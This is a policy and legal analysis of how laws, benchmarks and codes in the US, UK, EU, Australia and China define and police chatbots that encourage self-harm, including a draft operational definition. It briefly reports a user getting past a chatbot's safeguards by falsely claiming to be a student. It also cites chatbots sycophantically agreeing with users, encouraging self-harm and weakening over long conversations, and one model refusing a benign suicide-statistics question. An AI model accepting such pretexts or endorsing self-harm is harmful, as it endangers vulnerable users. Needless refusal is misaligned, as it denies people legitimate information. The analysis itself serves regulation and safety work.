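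AILuminate uses the word "enable" where the UK offence uses "assist". Under this standard, chatbots may describe self-harm and give information about it, but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. Ghosh and colleagues tell graders to allow common knowledge, meaning information that is generic, high-level and too indirect to act on. Chatbots must not go beyond common knowledge in a way that enables self-harm, even when the user has shown no sign of vulnerability. A response can break this rule by combining public facts into a plan of action. Graders are to assume that truly ambiguous cases are benign, and can flag borderline content for further review.

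### Why context decides

Clinicians assess a sentence in context. Saltz and Leibowicz describe risk as a spectrum that runs from self-injury without suicidal intent, through a passive wish to be dead, to planning and an attempt. People can move in either direction along it, sometimes within one conversation. Some signs are explicit, but others are indirect, such as remarks about being a burden or feeling cut off from other people.

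Suppose a chatbot writes, "It makes sense that you feel this way." A user who is ashamed of feeling low may be relieved and then talk to a friend, but a user who has just written that her family would be better off without her may read it as agreement. A grader who saw only the chatbot's sentence could not tell these cases apart.

It is fairer to judge a response by what the user had told the chatbot, including indirect signs, than by whether the user was truly at risk. The definition cannot depend on actual risk, because even specialists predict suicide poorly and most AI systems have no access to the best predictor, past behaviour. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that only three or four in every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

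These signs may accumulate over many messages. In November 2025 the child safety group Common Sense Media, working with Stanford psychiatrists, reported that leading chatbots handled explicit crisis messages better than before but consistently failed when symptoms emerged gradually. The chatbots processed each message independently, so they often missed what the testers called "breadcrumbs". A grader who reads messages one at a time would also miss these signs.

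### Six hard cases

AILuminate allows a chatbot to write a short story, at a user's request, in which a character talks a friend into self-harm, because characters in a narrative can say things that the chatbot itself may not. Ofcom is stricter because its guidance is about children. It treats a story or poem that meets the definition as harmful whatever its format, and one example is fan fiction that presents self-harm as a sophisticated response to problems. Instagram went further in 2019 and banned fictional depictions, according to Stamos. For adults the AILuminate rule seems right, but the exception should cover only stories about other people and exclude role-play in which the character addresses the user. A companion chatbot is often a character itself, so an exception for anything a character says could exempt the whole product.

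A historical question, such as how suicide rates changed during an economic depression, should be easy to classify. Ofcom allows facts and statistics that leave out methods, and AILuminate allows information. The greater risk with such questions is that a chatbot refuses to answer them. Saltz and Leibowicz report a 2025 study involving the research organisation RAND in which Google's Gemini would not directly answer a question about how many Americans die by suicide each year. But people can also falsely claim to be doing research. The primer cites a writer's account of getting past a chatbot's safeguards while he was suicidal by claiming to be a student. A definition can address both problems by allowing facts and statistics for everyone and ruling out usable detail about methods, whatever reason the user gives.

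Harm-reduction advice is for people who already self-harm and may not be ready to stop. Ofcom does not treat discussion of safe alternatives or ways to delay acting on an urge as harmful. It also accepts advice on covering healed scars, but not on concealing active wounds. It warns that some recovery content can be harmful because it encourages "less extreme" forms of self-harm. A nurse who explains how to care for a wound lacks the intention the UK offence requires, but AILuminate graders would have to decide whether the same explanation "enables" self-harm. A useful test is whether the advice is about recovering from an injury or causing one. Disagreement remains over advice on making the act itself less dangerous, which might prevent a serious injury but would also give instructions. A cautious government would leave such advice to clinicians.

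An adult with a terminal illness might ask how to apply for assisted dying in a place where it is lawful. Ofcom accepts political debate about assisted dying, but that exception does not cover a personal request. AILuminate lists suicide without an exception for lawful assistance, so a grader might fail a response that helped the user apply. English law shows how broad such wording can be. The test under the Suicide Act, set out in the Crown Prosecution Service's *Assisted Suicide*, also combines a "capable of" requirement with intention. The law firm Kangs Solicitors notes that the Act doesn't list the acts it covers, and that they could include giving information or advice, or helping someone travel to a clinic abroad. Whether assisted dying counts as suicide is a moral and political question, and the legislature should answer it in the definition. The definition could allow a chatbot to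 explain the law and the official procedure to adults, but not to recommend assisted dying.

Empathy can look like agreement. Therapists validate a patient's pain while gently challenging distorted thinking, for instance by examining with a patient whether he really is a burden. Saltz and Leibowicz contrast this with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whatever the user says. Dialectical behavioural therapy also acknowledges that self-harm serves a function, such as managing emotion, while teaching safer ways to meet the same need. A definition should therefore allow a chatbot to accept the feeling but not the act as a solution. The grader has to read the whole reply to see whether a sentence acknowledging why someone self-harms leads to an alternative.

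In the last case, a companion chatbot draws a user away from his friends over several weeks and gradually treats his death as a familiar subject, but no single message urges him to do anything. AILuminate tests one prompt and one response at a time, so it cannot detect this. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that it does not address harms that emerge through extended dialogue. Ofcom asks services to consider a post's context, such as hashtags and comments, but this helps little with a private conversation. The UK offence fits best because an "act" under the *Online Safety Act 2023* includes a course of conduct, so applying it to a chatbot would mean judging the whole history of the exchange.

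### A draft operational definition

A government could combine the more useful parts of these definitions as follows:

A chatbot encourages self-harm if, taking into account the whole conversation and any earlier conversations with the same user, its responses, individually or together, do any of these things:

1. urge, dare or pressure the user to self-harm, or to want to die;
2. present self-harm as a good, admirable, deserved or inevitable course for the user;
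3. agree with a wish or plan to self-harm that the user has expressed;
4. give instructions, help with planning or advice on concealment that goes beyond common knowledge;
5. discourage the user from telling someone or seeking help.

"Self-harm" means suicide, deliberate self-injury of any severity, and behaviour associated with an eating disorder. Encouragement counts even if nobody intended it and no harm followed. Graders treat a test user as the person the tester portrays.

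Sympathy for the user's feelings and advice on coping, recovery or the care of injuries are not in themselves encouragement. The same is true of facts, statistics and stories about other people if they leave out usable detail about methods. It is also true, for adults, of information about the law and official procedure on assisted dying where it is lawful.

The draft definition covers six of the seven kinds of conduct in the first table and leaves out failure to respond to a crisis. If it included that failure, a chatbot that missed a vague hint would add as much to the violation rate as one that urged a user to die. A separate duty to respond to crises could draw on a study by Santos and colleagues, which Saltz and Leibowicz summarise. Four mental health professionals defined five things a chatbot should do in a crisis: acknowledge the risk, express concern, encourage the user to seek help,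 name a specific resource and invite the user to keep talking. Few of the six models in the study consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open.

Several terms in the draft still require judgement. Graders will disagree most about the third item, because agreement with a plan and sympathy for the despair behind it sometimes differ only in tone. Worked examples would reduce the disagreement but not remove it. To apply the term "common knowledge", graders must judge what the public already knows. Ofcom warns that even minimal instructions may be enough for a child to copy, so the regulator might need a stricter version for services that children use. For assisted dying, the grader has to know whether the user is an adult and where they live, and the chatbot may not have that information.

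The slow drift remains the hardest to define. Under the draft, graders are to consider responses together, but it does not say how many ambiguous replies amount to encouragement, and any fixed number would be arbitrary. Graders would have to make something close to a clinical judgement about whether the chatbot's replies, taken as a whole, moved the user towards self-harm or away from it. MLCommons recognised the need for such expertise even for single responses. Its *Robust Assessment Standard* says it chose a company with roots in a Stanford psychiatry lab to evaluate responses in the suicide and self-harm category. A regulator could do the same for disputed conversations and publish the decisions, with private details removed, as precedents for operators and later graders.

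## How strict the duty is: "material", "foreseeable" and "reasonable measures"

Suppose graders agree on what counts as encouraging self-harm, and a careful operator still finds one such response in a million conversations. The operator has broken the law if it bans such responses outright, but probably hasn't if it requires reasonable measures to prevent them.

### Five degrees of strictness

A legislature can, roughly from strictest to least strict, ban the output, ban any product capable of it, ban products that pose an unreasonable risk of it, require reasonable measures to prevent it, or require only a protocol against it. US state legislators have tried four of these approaches for companion chatbots since 2025.

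| Duty | Law | Words that set the strictness |
|---|---|---|
| No such output | New York's S9051B (signed October 2026) | No design features that "at any point" generate it |
| No product capable of it | California's AB 1064 (vetoed October 2025) | "not foreseeably capable" |
| No unreasonable risk of it | None of these | |
| Measures to prevent it | Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 (May 2026) | "measures, that meet or exceed industry standards" |
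| Measures to prevent it | California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law (signed September 2026) | "Reasonable measures to prevent" |
| A protocol against it | California's SB 243 (signed October 2025) | "a protocol for preventing the production of" it |

The third duty is common in older product law. US federal vehicle safety law, for example, is meant to protect the public from "unreasonable risk" of accidents.

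New York's law comes closest to a flat ban. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that an operator may not provide to minors, or to anyone whose age it has not checked by an approved method. One is any design feature that generates outputs endorsing, promoting or facilitating suicide or self-harm. The law has no defence for an operator that took reasonable measures. But an operator might argue that a one-in-a-million response is a malfunction and so not a "design feature". If courts accepted that argument, the law would be much more lenient than it looks. The attorney general, who enforces the law, can also write rules under it and could settle the question before a case arises.

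At the other end of the scale, SB 243 requires an operator to maintain a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", to publish details of the protocol, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. SB 1119 left this wording in place (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). An operator with a genuine protocol has not necessarily broken the law if such content gets through anyway.

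SB 243 requires little effort but covers a lot of content. Read literally, "self-harm content" includes an answer about the history of suicide, or a supportive conversation with someone who self-injures. New York's law is much stricter but covers a narrower set of responses. A legislature therefore has to decide how strict the duty is separately from how much behaviour it covers, since making the duty lenient does not correct a careless definition of that behaviour.

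Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve states with such laws by September 2026 required a protocol, but the details are often vague. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that SB 243 calls for "evidence-based methods" of detecting suicidal thoughts without explaining which methods qualify.

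### Why a capability test may amount to a ban

AB 1064 would have barred an operator from offering a companion chatbot to children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviours, including encouraging self-harm. An operator could therefore have broken the rule even if its chatbot never did any of these things, whereas a ban on outputs is broken only when the chatbot produces a forbidden response.

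That describes every chatbot built on a current language model, because nobody can prove that such a model's violation rate is zero. Testers who find no failure in 100,000 conversations have shown that failures are rare, but the next conversation could still contain one.

The word "foreseeably" protects an operator less than it seems to. It excuses failures that nobody could have anticipated, but a harm can be foreseeable without being likely. This protection also weakens over time, since each lawsuit or published test makes the same failure easier to foresee. There have been several lawsuits over suicides, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations, so any operator could now anticipate that its chatbot might encourage self-harm.

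Suppose children have ten million conversations a year with a chatbot that commits a violation in one of every million. Under an output ban, the operator would commit about ten violations a year. It could pay the penalties and keep operating unless the state had the chatbot shut down. Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) lists a shutdown among the possible penalties under New York's law. Under a capability test, the whole product would be unlawful from the first day. The capability test is therefore harsher for a chatbot that rarely fails, even though the output ban allows no excuses.

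A court might read "capable" less literally, to mean likely in ordinary use. But a company deciding whether to admit teenagers could not rely on that reading.

### The veto of AB 1064

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. In his veto message (reprinted in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto*, 2025), he called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely and that the state cannot prepare them by denying them access to it. He offered to work on a new bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

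Newsom did not explain how the ban would come about, but a coalition of opponents led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association already had. Its argument relied more on the bill's vagueness than on failure rates. The coalition said that a chatbot giving ordinary weight-loss tips might be encouraging disordered eating if the user has an eating disorder, which the chatbot cannot detect unless the user mentions it. The bill also covered chatbots that put a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy, and the coalition asked how a chatbot should answer a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real.

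DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) later argued that similar wording in Connecticut may function as a ban on providing chatbots to minors, because it is hard to build guardrails that prevent particular outputs.

The bill's supporters replied that it was narrow. According to the Assembly's analysis, it covered a closed list of the most harmful behaviours, and amendments in the Senate had confined it to companion chatbots. Common Sense Media, which sponsored the bill, and its allies argued that the harms were "not incidental but the direct result of design choices", which would mean that companies could design their chatbots differently.

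The bill's definition partly supports this reply. A chatbot counted as a companion only if it retained information about the user to personalise the interaction, asked unprompted questions about emotions, and sustained a dialogue about personal matters. An operator could probably have escaped the bill by removing one of these features for children. That would have protected homework tutors, though the coalition read the definition as covering general-purpose models too.

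For companion chatbots, the bill's supporters had no real answer to the charge that it was a ban, and they may not have wanted to rebut it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, wrote that it would "prohibit the most harmful AI technologies", and gave emotionally manipulative companions as her example. A legislature can reasonably decide that children should not have such products, but banning them openly would be clearer than setting a safety test that none of them can pass.

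After Newsom vetoed AB 1064 and signed SB 243 instead, Bauer-Kahan said he had sided with "Big Tech" over bereaved families (Lima-Strong, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, 2025). Common Sense Media had withdrawn its support for SB 243 shortly before it passed because it believed negotiations had weakened the bill. Some of the trade groups that opposed AB 1064 had come to accept SB 243 as the milder alternative.

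Common Sense Media then helped to develop New York's bill, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. The Business Council, an employers' group, made the familiar objection in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an early draft would "effectively ban minors" from useful tools and impose strict liability (liability without fault). The final text omits some of the provisions the group attacked, such as a ban on chatbots referring to themselves as "I", but includes the flat ban on self-harm outputs.

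### Connecticut's change of wording

Connecticut's legislators first drafted a test based on what a companion was capable of doing, then dropped it. In early April 2026, the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) described a draft that barred operators from providing a companion to a minor if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion was capable of encouraging self-harm. The final law, in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), lets operators serve minors if they have instituted "measures, that meet or exceed industry standards, to prevent" such encouragement. DLA Piper's article in May and the survey by Tobey and colleagues in September both present the draft's test, rather than the final one, as the law.

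A duty to match industry standards is only as strict as the industry's usual practice. If every large operator relied on the same weak filter, a small operator could comply by installing it too. US negligence law does not usually let an industry set its own standard of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for losses in a storm because the tugs had no working radios for receiving weather warnings. Most tug owners did not then supply radios, but the court reasoned that a whole trade may lag behind in adopting a useful device. A duty to take "reasonable measures" allows a court to reach the same conclusion about chatbot operators.

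One advantage of Connecticut's wording is that an operator can look up what it has to do, at least once the industry has written down its standards. The law also requires a protocol for users of all ages, which must include measures to prevent outputs that encourage self-harm.

### SB 1119 as a mixture of rules

SB 1119, the bill that followed Newsom's veto, is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025. The legislature passed it by votes of 39 to 0 and 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. From July 2027, an operator that admits children will have duties of every type.

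| Part of the law | What it requires | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess and document risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot | Management-based |
| Mitigation | Take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks identified | Management-based |
| Listed behaviours | Take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of behaviour, including encouraging self-harm | Hybrid: states a result but judges the firm's efforts |
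| Crisis protocol | Mitigate "any material risk" of statements promoting self-harm, and refer users to a crisis service | Management-based, with prescriptive parts |
| Default settings | Limit use to one hour a session and two hours a day, and turn off push notifications and memory of past conversations | Prescriptive |

The risk assessment must summarise how the operator evaluated each kind of harm and cite the public benchmarks it consulted. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify running no other tests. Independent auditors will later check compliance. But the law sets no maximum violation rate, so the operator decides what rate to tolerate and learns whether a court agrees only if somebody sues.

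The duty to take reasonable measures is a duty to make a proper effort, although it looks outcome-based. French lawyers call this an obligation of means, as distinct from an obligation of result. An operator that has taken reasonable measures complies even if its chatbot encourages a child to self-harm. Taking no measures breaks the law, even if the chatbot never does this. Testing the chatbot's responses would provide useful evidence of how good the measures were, but it could not decide the case alone.

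The crisis protocol is more specific. If the operator finds a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

The time limits don't control what the chatbot writes, and it could encourage self-harm in the first minute. But if safeguards weaken over long conversations, shorter sessions address one cause of failure, and an inspector can check a timer far more easily than a million responses. The limits are also only defaults, which a parent can change but a child cannot.

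### Too prescriptive and too weak

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June, records complaints both that the bill was too strict and that it was not strict enough. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to "overly prescriptive and burdensome compliance obligations", and another trade group argued that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups. The Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective said they would support the bill only if it incorporated parts of New York's bill, which built on AB 1064. A teachers' union wanted a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate friendship or affection with children.

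These complaints are compatible because they concern different parts of the bill. The default settings, interface tests and paperwork are prescriptive or management-based, and a small operator will have to pay for all of them even if its chatbot is harmless. The self-harm duty itself is more lenient than New York's.

The final law is less strict than the June version. According to the committee's summary, the June version would have required measures that "prevent" the listed behaviours and a protocol to mitigate "any risk" of statements promoting self-harm. The final law requires "reasonable" measures and a protocol against "material" risk. The June version would also have required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk of harm. Under the final law, operators have to act only if there is a credible and imminent threat, and they can offer to connect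 the user to a crisis line instead of notifying the parent.

Most of the prescriptive parts were kept or expanded. The one-hour and two-hour limits remain, and the default ban on push notifications, which had covered only certain hours, now covers the whole day. The list of behaviours is also longer, with additions such as simulating romantic interest in the child.

Adding "reasonable" was defensible, because without it the law would have required measures that prevent every listed behaviour, and operators would have faced much the same problem as under AB 1064. "Material" is harder to defend because the law does not define it.

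### Three meanings of "material"

In a law against "material encouragement" of self-harm, "material" could have at least three meanings. It could mean serious, so that only encouragement of grave injury counts. It could mean probable, so that a chatbot breaks the rule only if it encourages self-harm often enough to matter. Or it could mean causally important, so that encouragement counts only if it makes a real difference to what the user does. The invented cases below have different results under each meaning.

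| What the chatbot does | Serious | Probable | Causally important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often encourages minor self-injury in users who had not considered it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Encourages suicide once in ten million conversations, with a user who was undecided | Yes | No | Yes |
| Often agrees with the suicide plans of users who had already decided | Yes | Yes | Arguably not |

An operator could defend itself in any of these cases by choosing the sense that suited it.

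Legislators mix these senses. One part of Connecticut's law, which covers the most powerful AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to damage on a similar scale. Here "material" describes the size of the risk, and "materially" describes the model's causal role. Elsewhere, the law requires companies that sell AI subscriptions to give consumers "material information", meaning information that matters to a decision.

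SB 1119 refers to "any material risk that the companion chatbot will generate a statement" promoting self-harm. "Material" seems most naturally to refer to probability, but courts sometimes treat an improbable risk as material. In *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), a case about a surgeon's duty to warn a patient, the High Court of Australia held that a risk of about one in 14,000 was material because the possible harm was blindness and a reasonable patient would have wanted to know. By that reasoning, a very low chance that a chatbot will promote suicide to a child could be material too. California's courts need not follow an Australian medical case, but an operator can't safely assume that a risk must exceed a few in a thousand to be material.

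The EU's AI Act uses the word "material" more carefully. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour. Under the article, this means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so causing them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. "Materially" is therefore about causation, and separate terms cover the seriousness ("significant harm") and probability ("reasonably likely") of harm.

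The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices interpret "materially distorting" in line with EU consumer law, which already used the phrase. They also confirm that the provider need not intend the distortion, since the Act covers effects as well as objectives. They give the example of a wellbeing chatbot that steers users into dangerous exercise habits, which may fall under the ban even if its provider did not intend that effect.

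Article 5 would still be a poor model for a complete rule on self-harm. A chatbot that bluntly agrees with a user's plan to self-harm may not be using a manipulative or deceptive technique. Article 5 also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, which might cover some of these cases, particularly those involving children. But this prohibition also requires a material distortion of behaviour, and a tester posing as a distressed teenager cannot show what a real teenager would otherwise have decided.

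The rule should address each question separately. The definition of encouragement should specify how serious the self-harm must be. The rule should not depend on whether the chatbot's words changed the user's mind, because graders can't observe that. If "material" remains, it should refer only to probability, and the regulator should eventually replace it with a number.

### "Reasonable" and "reasonably practicable"

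Whether a measure is reasonable depends partly on its cost. Under Judge Learned Hand's influential test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would prevent, which is the probability of the injury multiplied by its gravity. Californian judges and juries may not apply this as a formula, but it shows what a simple balance of costs and benefits would require.

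British safety law sets a stricter duty. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employer to ensure the health and safety of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts still follow *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which interpreted that phrase to mean that an employer may omit a precaution only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Suppose a system that screens every reply would cost an operator $3 million a year and prevent harm worth $2 million a year (both figures are invented). Hand's test would not require the operator to install it, but the British test probably would, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. If the system cost $200 million a year, neither test would require it.

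The British duty also differs in placing part of the burden of proof on the employer. Prosecutors have to show that the employer failed to ensure safety, and the employer must then prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. If a chatbot law followed this pattern, evidence that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm would be enough to start a case. The operator would then have to explain which safeguards it had considered and why it had rejected them. Under SB 1119, a prosecutor or family would ordinarily have to show that the operator's measures were unreasonable, and the company holds most of the evidence for that.

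A legislature could require an operator to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its chatbot does not encourage self-harm. This duty would fall near the empty third row of the first table. It would still be defined by the result, as in New York's law, but an operator that had done everything practicable could keep serving teenagers despite a rare failure, which would address Newsom's objection to AB 1064. An operator could not defend itself merely by showing that its competitors were equally careless.

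The drawback is uncertainty, which has already cost some small British firms money. Chatbot operators would find the calculation harder than most employers do. To judge whether a safeguard costs too much, an operator has to estimate how much harm it would prevent, and nobody yet knows how often a response that encourages self-harm leads to an injury.

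## How codes and technical standards fill in a broad duty

An operator that doesn't know which safeguards count as reasonable may find out only in court. To spare firms that uncertainty, many legislatures have another body write down in advance what is enough. The process has four steps:

1. The statute states the goal, for example that operators must prevent their chatbots from encouraging self-harm.
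2. A regulator, industry group or standards organisation writes a code that describes how to meet the goal, such as by screening every reply and having clinicians test the chatbot each month.
3. The law treats a firm that follows the code as complying with the duty.
4. A firm that prefers another method has to show that its method also meets the duty.

The code then works as a safe harbour, though the strength of the protection varies. Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 the protection is full, because a provider that uses the measures Ofcom recommends for a duty counts as having complied with it. EU product law gives only a "presumption of conformity", which an authority can rebut with evidence that the product falls short.

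A safe harbour moves some of the risk from the firm to the public. If an operator screens every reply as the code recommends and its chatbot still encourages a teenager to self-harm, a UK-style law would treat the operator as compliant. The regulator could only revise the code, and users would bear the risk until it did.

### Why firms follow the code

A firm is formally free to ignore the code and meet the goal in its own way, but doing so often leaves it worse off, as the invented figures below illustrate.

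| Yearly cost | Measures in the code | Operator's own method |
|---|---|---|
| Running the safeguard | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Proving that it works | $0 | $150,000 |
| Expected penalty | $0 | $100,000 |
| Total | $300,000 | $450,000 |

The expected penalty assumes a 5 percent chance that the regulator rejects the method and fines the operator $2 million. The operator's own method is a third cheaper to run and may also be safer, but the expected penalty makes following the code the better choice for the business. In the UK, a provider that departs from Ofcom's codes must keep a written record of which measures it left out, what it did instead and how that meets the duty. If a user is later injured, the provider will also have to explain to a court why it did not do what other providers did.

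Small operators benefit most from a code, since they are least able to design and defend a method of their own. But if almost every firm follows the code, the outcome-based rule becomes prescriptive in practice, even though the statute specifies only a result. The usual weaknesses of prescriptive rules then apply, since the code's measures may go out of date and firms have little reason to look for better ones.

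A code can avoid this by describing a test rather than a method. For example, it could treat an operator as compliant if its chatbot passed a set of test conversations, whatever safeguards the operator used. The regimes below mostly list measures or procedures instead.

| Place | Who writes the detail | What following it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Ofcom | The provider counts as complying |
| Australia | Industry, subject to the regulator's approval | The provider meets a binding code |
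| China | Government departments | The provider meets extra duties, but the ban on harmful content still applies |
| EU | European standards organisations | Authorities presume that the product complies |
| Colorado | The state attorney general | The operator has evidence of compliance, but usually no guarantee |

### A UK safe harbour that many chatbots do not need

The UK Act requires social media services that children are likely to use to have proportionate systems designed to prevent children from encountering content that encourages self-harm. Ofcom's codes turn duties like this into measures, such as checking users' ages and, for large search engines, showing crisis information in response to searches about suicide. A search engine that shows this information does not have to prove that it helped anyone.

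The safe harbour is irrelevant to many companion chatbots because the duty does not apply to them. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the Act covers a chatbot if it is, or is part of, a service where users share content, a search service or a service that publishes pornography. The law firm RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) concludes that many standalone chatbots fall outside the Act. Whether the Act covers a chatbot has little to do with how dangerous it is. A teenager could receive the same reply encouraging self-harm from a chatbot inside a social network, which the Act covers, and from a private companion app, which it may not.

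After people used Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make sexualised deepfakes, Ofcom investigated the social network X but decided not to investigate xAI, which provided Grok as a standalone app, according to the research centre CREATe. The government responded in February 2026 with a plan to bring all AI chatbots under online safety law, according to DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026).

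Ministers may not need another full Act to do this. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* reports that new legislation lets them amend the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation, which usually passes with less parliamentary debate. In June and July 2026 the government announced new protections for children online. But at the end of August, Ofcom reminded providers in an open letter that these announcements had not changed their current obligations (Griffiths, 2026, *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance*).

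Extending the duty to every chatbot would not by itself extend the safe harbour, because Ofcom wrote its codes mainly for posts, feeds and search results, which exist before a child sees them. A chatbot writes each reply during the conversation, so Ofcom would need to recommend measures for training, filtering and testing before operators had a list to follow.

### Australian codes written by the industry

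In Australia, industry associations draft the codes and the online safety regulator, eSafety, decides whether to register them. Registration makes a code binding, so a provider can't substitute another method that works as well unless the code allows it. eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) describes the codes as "drafted by industry, for industry". The legal test for registering them is whether they provide "appropriate community safeguards".

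Companies that draft their own codes may write themselves easy rules. The drafts were due in December 2024, but eSafety extended the deadline several times at the industry's request. In April 2025, eSafety told the industry that every draft still fell short of the protections it required, and set a deadline of 20 May for better ones. eSafety had a strong bargaining position because Australian law lets it write a binding standard itself if an industry's draft is inadequate. It had already done so for some services under an earlier set of codes.

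eSafety registered the last six codes in September 2025. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* gave companion chatbots as one of the reasons for them, citing allegations that some had encouraged suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating. According to eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025), the regulator encouraged the industry to focus the most substantial measures on material with growing evidence of harm, including high-impact material that encourages self-harm or suicide.

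The codes have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026. An operator must protect children from age-inappropriate content, either by preventing its chatbot from generating it or by using appropriate age assurance (eSafety, 2026). It must also provide crisis and mental health information. This choice of safeguards gives operators some freedom of method, but the required outcome is narrow. The codes aim to keep harmful responses away from children, so an operator that reliably excluded children could meet that aim even if its chatbot encouraged self-harm in adults.

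eSafety can direct a company to comply with a code, and a company that breaches the direction risks a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million. eSafety has said it will act on systemic non-compliance, so a single harmful response is unlikely to lead to a fine.

eSafety's findings on companion chatbots in March 2026 came from a different power. In October 2025, before the codes applied to these services, it had sent four companies notices requiring them to explain their safeguards. Two of the services, Nomi and Chub AI, reported that they had no dedicated trust and safety staff or moderators, according to eSafety. An inspector can establish a fact like that without judging any conversations. It doesn't show how often either chatbot encouraged self-harm, but it does suggest that nobody at either company had the job of finding out.

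### China's ban and its interventions

China's rules for AI services that imitate human personality and hold emotional conversations state the forbidden result directly. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that the final measures, issued on 10 April 2026, ban content that encourages, glorifies or hints at self-harm or suicide. Five government bodies jointly published the measures, which took effect on 15 July, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

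The draft officials released in December 2025 paired this ban with detailed instructions on how to comply. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), developers had to prepare template responses that comforted distressed users and encouraged them to seek professional help. If a user clearly raised self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation. The draft also called for promptly notifying the user's guardian or emergency contact (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*).

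A chatbot breaks the ban through what it writes, whereas the user's words trigger the interventions, even if the chatbot has done nothing wrong. Carrying out the interventions, such as handing the user to a counsellor, therefore doesn't excuse an operator whose chatbot has encouraged self-harm.

Carnegie calls the human takeover a striking and logistically complicated requirement. If a service has ten million users a week and one in 1,000 clearly raises self-harm, staff would have to take over 10,000 conversations a week. At half an hour each, this would take 5,000 hours, or 125 people working full time, and staff would be needed at night as well. A company might save money by hiring untrained staff, who would satisfy the wording of the rule but might handle a crisis worse than the chatbot would.

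Notifying a guardian carries different risks. Some teenagers might stop mentioning self-harm if they knew the company would tell their parents, and others might be in danger from their parents. A government that prescribes an intervention becomes responsible for finding out whether it helps, which would be the operator's job under a purely outcome-based rule.

### When the standards arrive late

The EU has combined broad goals with technical standards since the 1980s. Legislation lists "essential requirements" for a product, and the European Commission asks European standards organisations to write standards that set out the details. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's official journal, a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. *The European Union's AI Act* (Smuha, 2025) describes how the Commission adapted its existing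 scheme for toys, measuring instruments and medical devices to cover AI.

The AI Act applies this scheme to "high-risk" systems, whose providers must, for example, run a risk management system and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Companion chatbots are not usually high-risk, because companionship is not among the eight areas on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which include employment, education and law enforcement. The Act's ban on manipulation may apply to these chatbots instead. The high-risk rules still show what can happen to a broad duty when the detail is not ready.

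The Commission originally asked for the AI standards by April 2025. The standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, missed that date, and the work was still incomplete shortly before the first high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, from August 2027 to August 2028.

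The EU did not strictly have to wait for the standards, because following them is optional and providers could have shown directly that their systems met the essential requirements. But few providers would have known what evidence the authorities would accept, and small companies would have had the most trouble producing it. The postponement spared providers this difficulty but left the public without the protections for more than a year.

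A legislature that relies on a code therefore needs a plan in case the code isn't ready. Under the AI Act, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications" if the standards organisations fail to produce standards. A chatbot law could go further and include a simple safe harbour in the statute itself, with an expiry date to keep pressure on whoever is writing the permanent one.

### Who should make the value choices

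Smuha argues that the AI Act leaves critical regulatory tasks largely to AI providers, without adequate oversight or means of redress. Critics of standards bodies also object that the committees writing European standards consist mostly of volunteer experts, many employed by the companies that will have to comply. These experts are unelected, and civil society groups can rarely afford to send as many people.

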